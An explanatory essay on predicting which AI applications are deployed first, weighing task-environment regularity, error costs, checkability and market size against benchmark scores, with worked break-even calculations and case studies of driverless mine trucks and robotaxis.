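# Predicting which AI applications are deployed first from the structure of their task environments

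## What counts as deployment, and what is meant by a task environment

AI reaches different kinds of work at different times, and investors, regulators and the people who do the work all have reason to predict the order. Some forecasters use scores on capability benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing systems, usually by average accuracy. Others look at how regular and bounded the work's setting is, how serious a mistake would be, and how much money the work is worth each year.

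The two approaches can give different answers. By the common account, systems that read medical images matched radiologists on some tests years before coding assistants (programs that write and edit software) worked well. Coding assistants still spread faster. If test scores determined the order of deployment, the imaging systems would have spread first.

No study has settled which approach predicts better, but four applications allow a rough test: driverless vehicles, warehouse robots, coding assistants and AI that reads medical images. Driverless vehicles worked in mines years before they worked on city streets, and warehouse robots carried shelves years before they picked single items. Counting these uses separately gives six deployments to put in order.

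### When an application counts as deployed

Deployment is the paid or routine use of a system on real work, which excludes demonstrations, trials and test scores. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the process leading to deployment into four stages. Invention yields new methods, innovation turns them into products, adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of that use. Adoption can stay unchanged for years after a major advance in methods.

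Three milestones mark how far a deployment has got:

- First paid use: a customer pays for the system to do real work, with or without a person supervising it.
- Unattended use: the system acts routinely, and no person approves each action or output before it takes effect.
- Majority use: more than half of the workers or sites in the target market use the system, or more than half of the cases go through it.

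Which of two applications is deployed first can depend on the milestone used to define deployment. In an invented example, a robot that mows golf courses at night goes on sale in 2010 and works unattended from its first week, but by 2025 only one course in ten has bought it. A program that drafts replies for customer-service staff goes on sale in 2020, and by 2023 most staff in the trade use it, though they still read every reply before sending it. The mower comes first by paid use and by unattended use. The drafting program comes first by majority use, a milestone the mower has not reached.

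Majority use can also overstate adoption, because it counts users however little they use the technology. A study cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The boundary of unattended use is also imprecise. Use still counts as unattended if a remote operator watches twenty machines and steps in when one stops, because nobody approves each movement in advance.

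### The setting of a task

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig describe a task environment in terms of the measure of success, the surroundings, the means of acting and the sensors. A driverless taxi's surroundings include pedestrians, stray animals, road works, police cars and potholes. For comparing workplaces, it is enough to define the task environment more narrowly, as everything the system must perceive and act on while doing the task, including people, objects, software and rules.

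Russell and Norvig sort environments along seven dimensions. They ask whether the sensors show everything that matters, whether other agents with aims of their own are present, and whether chance affects what happens next. They ask whether one decision changes later ones, whether the world moves while the machine computes, and whether states and actions come in separate steps or vary smoothly. Their last dimension, whether the designer knows how actions lead to outcomes, describes the designer more than the task, so they leave it out when they classify examples. Five of their ten examples come out like this:

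| Task | Sensors show | Other agents | Chance | Decisions | While the machine computes | States and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess with a clock | Everything | Yes | No | Linked | Only the clock runs | Separate steps |
| Taxi driving | A part | Yes | Yes | Linked | The world changes | Smooth |
| Medical diagnosis | A part | No | Yes | Linked | The world changes | Smooth |
| Image analysis | Everything | No | No | Independent | Only the score changes | Smooth |
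| Part-picking robot | A part | No | Yes | Independent | The world changes | Smooth |

Taxi driving gets the hard answer in every column. Image analysis gets the easy answer in most columns, but medical diagnosis does not. Russell and Norvig add that the answers depend on where the task's boundaries are drawn: choosing a diagnosis from a list of symptoms is a single decision, while ordering a series of tests and following the patient involves a sequence of decisions. This may partly explain the radiology puzzle, since labeling a scan in a test is an image-analysis task, while the hospital's task is closer to diagnosis.

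The classification does not cover money, who would notice a mistake, or the two properties forecasters cite most often, regularity and boundedness. Regularity is how closely one instance of a task resembles the next, which is high for stamping library books and low for answering a four-year-old's questions. Boundedness is how much nature or a rule limits the range of situations the system can encounter.

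Chess is bounded but not regular. The rules fix every legal move and the number of positions is finite, but players constantly meet new ones. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table listing the right response to every possible sequence would need at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. Driving the same road to work each morning is regular but unbounded. Nearly every trip repeats the last one, but nothing rules out a loose horse on the road. A machine's average score over a thousand trips hardly changes if it fails on the one with the horse, so a high score can hide that failure.

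An engineered environment is one that someone has altered to make it more regular or bounded for the machine, and a natural environment is one that the machine has to handle as it is. David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) points out that car factories used robots to fit windscreens on the assembly line, while the firms that replaced broken windscreens sent technicians. The two jobs involved much the same part in different surroundings. Russell and Norvig's example is a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, where the lighting never varies, only familiar parts come past, and the robot can only accept or reject. It is mainly whoever controls the site who can engineer it in this way. A factory owner can fix the lamps and the position of every part, but a repairer who drives out to a customer's car can do neither.

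### Checks, mistakes and money

Checkability is how easily and quickly a person or a machine can tell whether an output is right before it does harm. A newly cut key is easy to check by trying it in the lock, whereas tax advice is hard to check because a mistake may surface only in an audit three years later.

Checkability and regularity are different properties, though many dull jobs have both. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, gives examples that separate them. A routine bug fix is familiar and easy to check, while a new algorithm that comes with automatic tests is unfamiliar but still easy to check. A standard report is familiar, but a person has to read it to check it. Product strategy is neither familiar nor checkable. Even when a task is easy to check, some human work remains, because knowing that an answer is wrong does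 not tell anyone what the right one is. Checking also has a cost, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models automation as requiring both that a machine can produce the output cheaply and that a human can verify it affordably.

The cost of an error is the expected loss from one mistake that nobody catches in time, including harm, liability and repair. It can be high even when checking is easy. A pharmacist can check a drug dose in seconds, but a wrong dose that goes unnoticed can kill. It can also be low when checking is hard. A viewer has to watch a recommended film to know whether the recommendation was good, but a bad one only wastes an evening. The cost of an error and the difficulty of checking both affect the break-even error rate, which is the highest rate of uncaught errors at which the system is still worth using.

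Market size is the yearly value, at current wages and prices, of the work that the system could take over or speed up. A town spends more on haircuts than on repairing church organs, even if each organ repair is expensive, so haircuts are the larger market. Market size doesn't depend on the builder's sales, so a hair-cutting robot could have a very large market even if nobody bought one.

A capability benchmark gives every system the same questions and marks the answers the same way. Performance on a benchmark can differ greatly from reliability on the job. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. One input to the model was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,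 which revealed the answer in testing but didn't help with patients whom nobody had yet diagnosed.

Benchmark scores also have to be judged against the success rate that an application needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the most quoted measures of AI progress, the "50% time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains this as the time that people need for software tasks which an AI solves with 50% probability. A tool that fails half the time can be useful to a programmer with good automatic tests, but a self-driving taxi must be far more reliable. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al.) argues that benchmarks sometimes also understate what deployed systems can do, because they favour tasks that a computer can grade and that run on small budgets over short periods.

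### From routine tasks to verifiable ones

Economists were predicting automation from the structure of tasks well before current AI. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) calls a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. The paper combines official descriptions of job tasks with American employment data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, the labour spent on routine tasks fell and the labour spent on nonroutine problem-solving rose, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, the same shift was small and statistically insignificant. This timing makes it hard to explain the whole change by causes other than computers, such as rising education.

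A task can be regular without being routine in this sense. Reading the handwriting on a cheque is repetitive and has a narrow range of answers, yet Autor and colleagues classed it as nonroutine, together with driving through city traffic, because nobody could write down the rules. In a footnote they allowed an exception, crediting the economist Herbert Simon with observing in 1960 that control over the environment can substitute for flexibility. By 2015 Autor thought engineers could get round the missing rules by regularising the surroundings or by having a machine infer the rules from examples, though he found the results of machine learning inconsistent at the time.

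Machine learning has improved a great deal since, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has drawn a forecast from how it works. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, a blog post of November 2025, holds that in the 1980s the most predictive feature of a job was specifiability, meaning whether a programmer could spell out its steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. A neural network needs no such list of steps. Its developer sets an objective and an automatic search finds a program that does well against it. The feature to look at is therefore verifiability, which comes down to whether a system can practise the task. Karpathy sets three conditions for the practice environment:

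- resettable: the system can start a new attempt;
- efficient: it can make a great many attempts;
- rewardable: some automated process can score each attempt.

Chess meets all three conditions, and the program AlphaZero within hours learned to play it better than any human by playing against itself. Choosing a company's strategy meets none of them. Karpathy uses these conditions to explain why current AI is strong in mathematics and code but weaker at tasks that combine real-world context with common sense.

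The post gives no data for its argument, but later measurements fit it. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving on tasks where a computer can check the answer but lagged on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

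Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, turned a similar idea into an index. They had a language model score 17,951 tasks from an American database of occupations on eight traits, including how one verifies the result, how easily software can simulate the setting, and how much instances vary. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks scored highest. The index rates how readily AI could learn a task, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. It gives zero to physical tasks, which make up 43.9% of the total, so it does not help compare applications such as trucks and warehouse robots.

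Verifiability in Karpathy's sense also differs from checkability in use. Weather forecasting is well suited to training because forecasts can be scored automatically against the next day's weather, and archives hold decades of examples. But a couple planning an outdoor wedding cannot check the forecast beforehand. Verifiability should improve a system's abilities, and so its benchmark scores, while checkability lets customers tolerate the errors that remain.

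### A claim that could fail

Forecasts of automation have often been too vague to test. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed work up to 2023 and found that only surveys of experts gave dates. It also found that predictions can be hard to falsify when they ignore the practicalities of deployment. Ratings of which occupations AI could automate barely agreed, and even in the closest pair, one rating explained only 8% of the variance in the other.

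The claim is that ranking the six deployments by their task environment, the seriousness of errors and market size matches the actual order of their dates more closely than ranking them by benchmark scores. The evidence supports this claim if regular, bounded work came into use first where errors have minor consequences and the market is large, even if test scores lagged. It favors benchmarks if systems entered use in roughly the order in which they reached expert scores, and knowing the features adds nothing. Cases where both rankings give the same answer do not help to choose between them.

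The two deployments of driverless vehicles and the two of warehouse robots look like the best evidence that features of the task environment predict deployment order, since similar technology arrived years apart in different settings. A defender of benchmarks could fairly reply that city streets are harder than mines, and that a proper test of city driving would have shown it. That reply works only if someone ran such a test at the time and the scores were low. The case for the features is also vulnerable to hindsight, since someone who already knows the dates can easily convince themselves that the early settings were "regular".

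The rival predictors overlap. Tasks with clear right answers are the easiest to benchmark and train on, and often the easiest to check in use, so a high score and an early deployment may share a cause. Distinguishing the predictors requires cases where scores ran well ahead of use, or use well ahead of scores. Each milestone should also be judged separately, because a large market could bring first paid use forward while the risk of serious errors delays unattended use for years.

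## Why environment, error cost and market size might set the order

A firm that considers giving some of its work to an AI system has to compare the wages it would save with everything the system would cost, including its mistakes. The comparison fits on one line:

Yearly gain = N × (w − c − k − (p − h) × L) − F

The letters stand for the following:

- N: the number of tasks a year
- w: what a person costs per task
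- c: what it costs to run the system on one task
- k: what it costs to check one output
- p and h: the share of tasks on which the machine (p) or the person (h) makes an error that nobody catches in time
- L: the cost of one such error
- F: the yearly fixed cost of fitting the system to its setting, such as engineering, training data and changes to the site

The product (p − h) × L is the extra loss per task from letting the machine do the work. Using the system pays when the yearly gain is above zero. To find the break-even error rate, set the gain to zero, divide by N and solve for p:

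p* = h + (w − c − k − F/N) / L

### A worked example

Suppose a firm pays $10 for each supplier invoice that a clerk matches to an order. An AI system would cost $0.50 per invoice to run and $1.50 to check. It would also have a fixed cost of $1 million a year, or $1 per invoice if the firm handles a million invoices a year. The firm would save $7 per invoice before any difference in errors. If an uncaught mismatch costs $20 to fix and clerks miss one on 1% of invoices, the break-even error rate is 1% + 7/20, or 36%, so the firm could gain from a system that gets a third of its invoices wrong.

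Suppose the saving is still $7 per task, but the task is inspecting welds on gas pipes. An uncaught bad weld costs $100,000, and human inspectors make such an error on one weld in 10,000. The break-even error rate is 0.01% + 7/100,000, or 0.017%, which is about one weld in 5,900. This is some 2,000 times lower than for the previous task, because each extra mistake wipes out the saving on about 14,300 welds.

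As L rises further, the second part of the formula shrinks towards zero and p* approaches h, so the machine has to be about as reliable as the person it replaces. But if the machine makes fewer uncaught errors than the person, p − h is negative and a higher L increases the gain from using the machine.

Market size matters because the firm spreads F over its tasks. With the same $1 million of fixed cost, a smaller volume of work changes the result like this:

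| Tasks a year | Fixed cost per task | Saving per task before errors | Break-even rate, invoices | Break-even rate, welds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $1 | $7 | 36% | 0.017% |
| 200,000 | $5 | $3 | 16% | 0.013% |
| 125,000 | $8 | $0 | 1% | 0.010% |
| 100,000 | $10 | −$2 | None | 0.008% |

In the last row, the machine costs $2 more per task than the person. It can't save money on invoices at any error rate, because even a perfect machine would avoid only 20 cents' worth of mistakes on each one. A perfect machine would avoid $10 worth of mistakes on each weld, so a very accurate one could still save money there.

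*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) develops a fuller version of this comparison for a firm with several layers of management. It also spreads a fixed cost over the number of deployments, and it divides the risk from AI into unreliable output, breaches of rules and damage to reputation, all of which belong in L. In its basic case, the firm gives the whole task to the cheapest option, so a small change in cost can move all of the work from people to machines at once. The paper describes what a cost-minimising firm would do and doesn't test whether firms behave this way.

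### How the setting changes the error rate

A system's error rate is an average over the situations it meets, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose the weld-inspecting machine errs on 0.005% of ordinary welds and 5% of unusual ones, and one weld in a hundred is unusual. Its overall error rate is then 0.055%, about three times the break-even rate, and nine tenths of its errors come from the unusual welds. If the firm sends those welds to a person, the machine's error rate on the rest is 0.005% and using it pays, even though the machine itself has not improved.

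Engineering the environment can do the same thing, but it costs money. Suppose the firm spends another $2 million a year on fixed lamps, clamps and stricter preparation, so that unusual welds no longer occur. At a million welds a year, this adds $2 to the cost of each weld and lowers the break-even rate from 0.017% to 0.015%, and the machine's rate is still well below that. At 200,000 welds a year, it adds $10 and lowers the break-even rate to 0.003%, so the machine no longer pays. Sites with too few welds to justify the spending therefore have to wait for a machine that can handle the work as it is.

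### How much vision work is worth automating

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to estimate F and N across an economy, and it concerns computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. From a US government database of nearly 20,000 job tasks, Svanberg, Li and colleagues picked 420 that computer vision might do, such as checking products for defects. They surveyed people familiar with these tasks about how accurate a worker has to be, estimated the cost of building and running a system that accurate over five years, and compared it with the wages firms pay for the same work. They put engineering alone at $1.765 million at the start and about $243,000 a year after that.

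In one study's example, a bakery has five bakers earning $48,000 each, and checking ingredients makes up about 6% of their work. A camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming, and single firms would gain from automating only 23% of that pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If one system could do each task for the whole country, 88% of vision-task pay would be worth automating. Cheaper technology made less difference than scale. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share worth automating for single firms rose to 49%.

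Svanberg and colleagues assume that the machine is as accurate as the worker. This makes p equal to h, so the error term vanishes and their study tests the argument about market size but not the one about error costs. Accuracy still matters indirectly, because a more accurate system costs more to build, but the estimates of this effect are the weakest. About 40% of the tasks need accuracy above 95%, which is beyond the range of the cost data, and the engineering costs come from a single project that was not a vision system. The evidence from outcomes is also thin. Their measures explained 10.9% of the variation in Americans' risk of unemployment between 2010 and 2020, compared with 10.7% for the best earlier measure, and unemployment is a poor proxy for the use of AI.

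*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from the same research group, allows for partial automation of tasks. It estimates that single firms would automate 10.8% of vision work, measured by pay, of which only 2.4 points would be full automation. The share automated rises to 96.7% if one system serves a whole industry group. The estimate for single firms is less than half the earlier one, even though it includes partial automation, so the level clearly depends on modelling choices. The effect of scale is large in both studies.

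Li and colleagues also offer some evidence on the environment by comparing more and less bounded tasks. Their model predicts that, with the same modest training budget, AI replaces 80% of the labour in a task with two possible answers and 35% in a task with 500. Airport security screeners sort what they see into fewer than ten categories on average, while zoologists who identify species choose among more than 250. At the scale of an industry group, nearly all of the screeners' vision work is worth automating, but only about half of the zoologists' is. These automation figures are calculations, not records of what airports and zoologists have bought.

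The jump from single firms to whole industries suggests that a product thousands of buyers can use unchanged should enter paid use before one that must be fitted to each site. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that many vision products can be used unchanged. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound scans, firms guard their data, and persuading many separate firms to share a platform is slow and expensive. One manufacturer they studied wanted software to recognise its own spare parts in customers' photographs, but a general model was unlikely to have been trained on enough images of those parts. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the same researchers call this customisation the "last mile". They conclude that the cost of systems has to fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating to grow linearly.

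### Paying for a check

Checking raises k and lowers p. A $1.50 check is worth buying if it cuts expected loss by more than $1.50, which means lowering the rate of uncaught errors by more than 1.5/L. For the invoices that is 7.5 percentage points, so once the machine's own error rate is below 7.5%, even a perfect check costs more than it saves, and the firm should let the system run unattended. For the welds it is 0.0015 points, or one error in about 67,000 welds, so the firm should keep its checkers long after the machine has become accurate. First paid use and unattended use can therefore be many years apart, and the gap should be longer where errors are expensive.

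Checking can also make a mediocre AI useful. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. In its main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If the worker hands over every task, catches half of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, the success rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 78%, which is better than either alone. But the worker's best choice is usually all or nothing, and a tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can reverse it. A worker who is poor at checking may sensibly hand everything over and check nothing, since the employer bears most of the loss. The rate of uncaught errors therefore depends on the people using the AI as well as on the AI itself.

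In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu calculate the cost of checking an output by dividing the time until the truth about it comes out by the checker's experience, then multiplying by the checker's wage. A compiler (a program that turns code into a form a computer can run) reports some mistakes within milliseconds, whereas an investor may wait years to learn whether backing a start-up was a mistake. Experience shortens the wait, because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out, but it also raises the wage. An expert with three times the experience who charges four times as much makes the check a third more expensive.

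They then sort tasks by this cost and by the cost of automating them:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Applications in the safe zone should be deployed first. Catalini, Hui and Wu say that the first widely adopted AI products clustered where people can verify an output in seconds: chat, images and short pieces of code. They give no data for this, and hindsight could bias this claim too. Karpathy's verifiability argument also implies that code would come early, but because machines can practise on it, which lowers p, whereas the argument here depends on a low k.

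The runaway risk zone is a problem for any forecast based on checking. Automation there is cheap and the harm from mistakes often falls on other people, so firms may deploy without checking. In a firm's decision, L is only the part of the loss that the firm expects to pay. An expensive check should therefore delay unattended use where courts or insurers make the firm pay the whole loss, but it may not delay it elsewhere. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that companies often ship AI-written code that nobody has fully reviewed. Some use a second AI as the checker, which makes k very small, but two systems that share assumptions can make the same mistakes, so p may hardly change.

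### What a benchmark score measures

A capability benchmark estimates an average value of p in the formula, usually with nobody checking the output, and doesn't measure the other seven quantities. This matters less when comparing two systems on one task, because the one with the better score will often be the better buy. But predicting the order of deployment requires comparing different tasks, and the break-even rates for the invoices and the welds differ by a factor of 2,000.

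The size of a test also limits how low an error rate it can establish. If a system answers n randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule. A perfect score on 544 questions would show that the rate is below roughly 0.55%, which is low enough for the invoices. To show that it meets the 0.017% needed for the welds, a system would have to inspect about 17,600 typical welds without an error.

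*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) is a test of 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some AI model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and obscure its worst.

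The 14% shortfall shows how far a model with a good average can be from dependable, even on easy material. It is not an estimate of p for any job, because it counts a question as failed if the model gets any version of it wrong, and the researchers chose a kind of question that models tend to get wrong. A firm with the invoice task could ignore the difference between 3% and 14%, since both are below 36%. For the welds, both error rates are far too high.

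In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) explains why a benchmark average can mislead even when the questions are fair. He compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, where long spans between pylons are dangerous. If a bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate an average of at most 6 metres should therefore not cross, even though the simple average is within that limit. Similarly, a benchmark that gives every area of knowledge equal weight understates how often users end up in the areas where the model is weak.

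Gans shows that when the gaps in knowledge fall at random, users face twice the expected error measured by such a benchmark. A firm that relies on the score and uses the system for everything will adopt too early. Improving the model doesn't remove the bias. If a bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, doubling the pylons shortens them to 1 and 4 metres, but a walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. Knowing where the gaps are does help, because a user can then rely on the system where it is good and avoid it elsewhere. Restricting a machine to a bounded setting is a crude way of doing this.

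The result is a theorem about a simplified model and uses no data on firms. The bias disappears if the benchmark samples questions from real work in proportion to how often they come up. Gans also describes the opposite mistake, in which users who can't see where a tool fails may avoid it altogether, even if it scores well on the benchmark and would serve them well on many tasks.

### Institutions or general capability

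The formula treats p, k and F as differing from task to task and changing slowly. People who forecast AI disagree about whether this will stay true. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute defends the view that the costs of errors and the habits of institutions set the pace. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A new ability has no effect on work until people adopt a product and reorganise their work around it.
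2. Where mistakes are serious, firms and regulators want evidence from real use before they let a system act alone, and such evidence accumulates slowly.
3. Better models do little to speed up either process.
4. So deployment moves at the speed of institutions, and low-stakes uses come first.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace, and they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

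The third step is the weakest. A much better model can make reorganising unnecessary by fitting into existing work. It can also be used without the institution's knowledge. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites the management researcher Ethan Mollick on employees who use AI heavily and hide it from their managers. And if firms don't pay for the harm they cause, competition pushes them to deploy before the evidence is available. The defender can answer that these effects are strongest where errors do little harm and work is private, which is true of drafting a report but not of driving a truck.

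The capability view starts from a forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published this forecast in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

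That is a forecast of ability, and deployment takes further steps. If AI beats experts at virtually everything, then p is below h on virtually every task, and high error costs become a reason to use the machine. The same AI could do the engineering that makes up most of F, so deployment in small markets would no longer be delayed. It could do much of the checking too. Differences between tasks would then have less effect on when AI is deployed, and uses that might have arrived decades apart would arrive almost together. Researchers at Brookings offer some support for this. They point out that almost any level of performance is available at some price, so progress in AI amounts to getting the same performance for less. On that reading, rising capability is itself a fall in F.

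The strongest objection to the capability view is that a machine can be better than an expert without anyone being able to tell. Before putting a system in charge of the welds, someone has to be confident that its error rate is below 0.017%, which takes thousands of real welds however capable the system is. A good average may also hide the cases the system handles badly, the long spans in Gans's bridge. Intelligence alone can't supply some of F, since the manufacturer's photographs of its spare parts stay private until the manufacturer shares them. Someone also has to pay when the system is wrong, which is a matter for law and insurance. A defender of the capability view can reply that a sufficiently able AI would also find faster ways to gather evidence, such as good simulations, but whether a regulator would accept them again depends on institutions.

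The two views predict different things once a machine becomes more reliable than the people it would replace. If institutions set the pace of deployment, unattended use should still lag by years wherever a mistake can kill someone. If capability sets the pace, the lag should shrink quickly, and it should shrink most where errors are most serious, because a safer machine brings the largest benefit there.

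## Driverless vehicles in mines and on city streets

A haul truck in an open-pit mine and a robotaxi (a driverless taxi that passengers order by phone) both have to follow a road, keep clear of other vehicles and stop for obstacles. Mines could buy driverless trucks in 2008, twelve years before the public could first hail a driverless Waymo taxi, in Phoenix.

### How a mine runs trucks without drivers

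The Japanese machinery maker Komatsu was the first company to sell a driverless haulage system, which it calls FrontRunner. Its 1,000th FrontRunner truck, which carries 290 tonnes, started work at a gold mine in Nevada in April 2026, according to International Mining's *Komatsu commissions 1,000 autonomous ultra-class trucks* (2026). Komatsu's customers have moved 11.5 billion tonnes with the system since 2008.

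A system of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. Surveyors record the haul roads, and the control system stores them as a map of lanes with speed limits. The mine updates the map as the pit moves.
2. Each truck finds its position on the map with a satellite receiver. A fixed station on the site sends corrections that bring the error well below a metre.
3. A central computer decides which truck goes to which shovel and sends each one its course and speed by radio. It reserves stretches of road so that two trucks never have a claim on the same one.
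4. The shovel carries a satellite receiver too, so the computer can work out where a truck must stop to be under the bucket.
5. Radar and laser sensors on the truck look for obstacles, and the truck slows or stops if they find one.
6. The mine keeps unauthorised people out of the area. Every staffed vehicle that goes in carries a transmitter, so the computer knows where it is.

Robotaxis on ordinary streets also use maps, satellite positioning and obstacle sensors, so these don't explain the twelve years. The mine differs because its closed gate and transmitters change the truck's environment. A truck that receives the position of every other vehicle by radio doesn't have to recognise a pickup in a dust cloud or guess whether it is about to turn. Central dispatch is software, but it works this well only because one company controls all the traffic. The company's rules remove most of the difficulty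 that comes from other drivers with their own aims. Komatsu also sells driverless water trucks, which help maintain the roads, so the mine can automate part of the upkeep of its engineered environment.

Closing the site makes errors less harmful as well as less frequent. A loaded haul truck could crush a car, but few people are near one, and most failures only damage a machine or reduce production. The truck can also stop safely in almost any situation it can't interpret, because the computer will hold the trucks behind it so that none hits it at speed.

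Suppose a truck that runs day and night needs four or five drivers at $100,000 each. A mine with 50 driverless trucks would then save at least $20 million a year in wages, which can pay for surveying, radio equipment and fencing. A mine with five trucks would save a tenth of that and still need most of the same equipment. This may be part of the reason why Komatsu, despite deploying early in an engineered environment, took almost 18 years to reach 1,000 trucks, an average of fewer than 60 a year.

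### From supervised rides to driverless ones

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009. In 2018 it won permission to test cars without a driver on California's public roads (Billington, 2018, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*). That December it began charging for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, though most rides had an employee behind the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the public there in 2020 and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023.

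The service then spread faster. By September 2026 it covered 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than in September 2025, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of the state regulator's data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

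Waymo follows the same sequence in each new city. It first maps the streets and tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, as it planned to do in Germany from the autumn of 2026 (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026), and later removes the drivers. The last steps can now take only a few months, as in San Diego and Tampa. In July 2026 Waymo was about to remove the human supervisors there (Holt, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, 2026). It began admitting people from a sign-up list in September and opened the service to anyone with the app on 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

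When a driverless car meets something it can't interpret, it can stop and ask a remote employee for information. Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about one every 206 miles. This still counts as unattended use, but the remote help adds to the cost of running the system, as do miles driven without a rider. Those made up 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California that quarter, up from 41.1% the quarter before.

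Apollo Go, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, is similar in size to Waymo. It gave 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, with a peak of more than 300,000 a week, while Waymo's September total in California works out at about 357,000 a week. By February 2026, Apollo Go's total had passed 20 million rides, according to Baidu's filing with the Hong Kong stock exchange.

Tesla is far behind Waymo. Its executives said in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised in six cities, as Smart Cities Dive reported, while Waymo had passed 220 million driverless miles by March. Some of Tesla's cars run without anyone at the wheel in Texas and Florida, but a safety driver still rides along in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to EVwire. When Tesla extended its service area to all of greater Austin in June, Electrek (2026) counted only 20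 vehicles there and remarked that enlarging a service area only means redrawing its boundary on a map.

### The box on the map

That box is part of what engineers call the operational design domain: the roads, areas, speeds, times of day and weather in which a system may drive. A car with a small domain might drive only in one suburb, in daylight, below 45 miles per hour and in dry weather. The system must not drive itself outside the domain, so a robotaxi company can limit its task environment by choosing where and in what conditions its cars drive, without owning the roads or altering them as a mine alters its site.

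Waymo's domain has grown along several of these lines. In California it could at first operate mainly on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and within the city limits of Los Angeles (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). On 21 November 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged the permitted area in both northern and southern California, adding San Diego and Sacramento among other places. The same approval let Waymo deploy a new vehicle, the Ojai, according to Waymo's letter to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides whether a company may charge passengers. Waymo filed its request with the CPUC on 28 January 2026, and the commission's approval took effect on 14 August (CPUC, 2026).

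The commission's data now list 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties as Waymo's area, up from 1,796 in five. Hubbard warns that this is closer to a statement of intent than a measure of growth, because the trip figures for each tract are secret. Actual coverage also grew. In June it was more than 1,400 square miles in 11 cities, according to Electrek, and in October Waymo added nearly 250 more in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Denver, one of the places Waymo opened in September, adds regular snow to its operating conditions.

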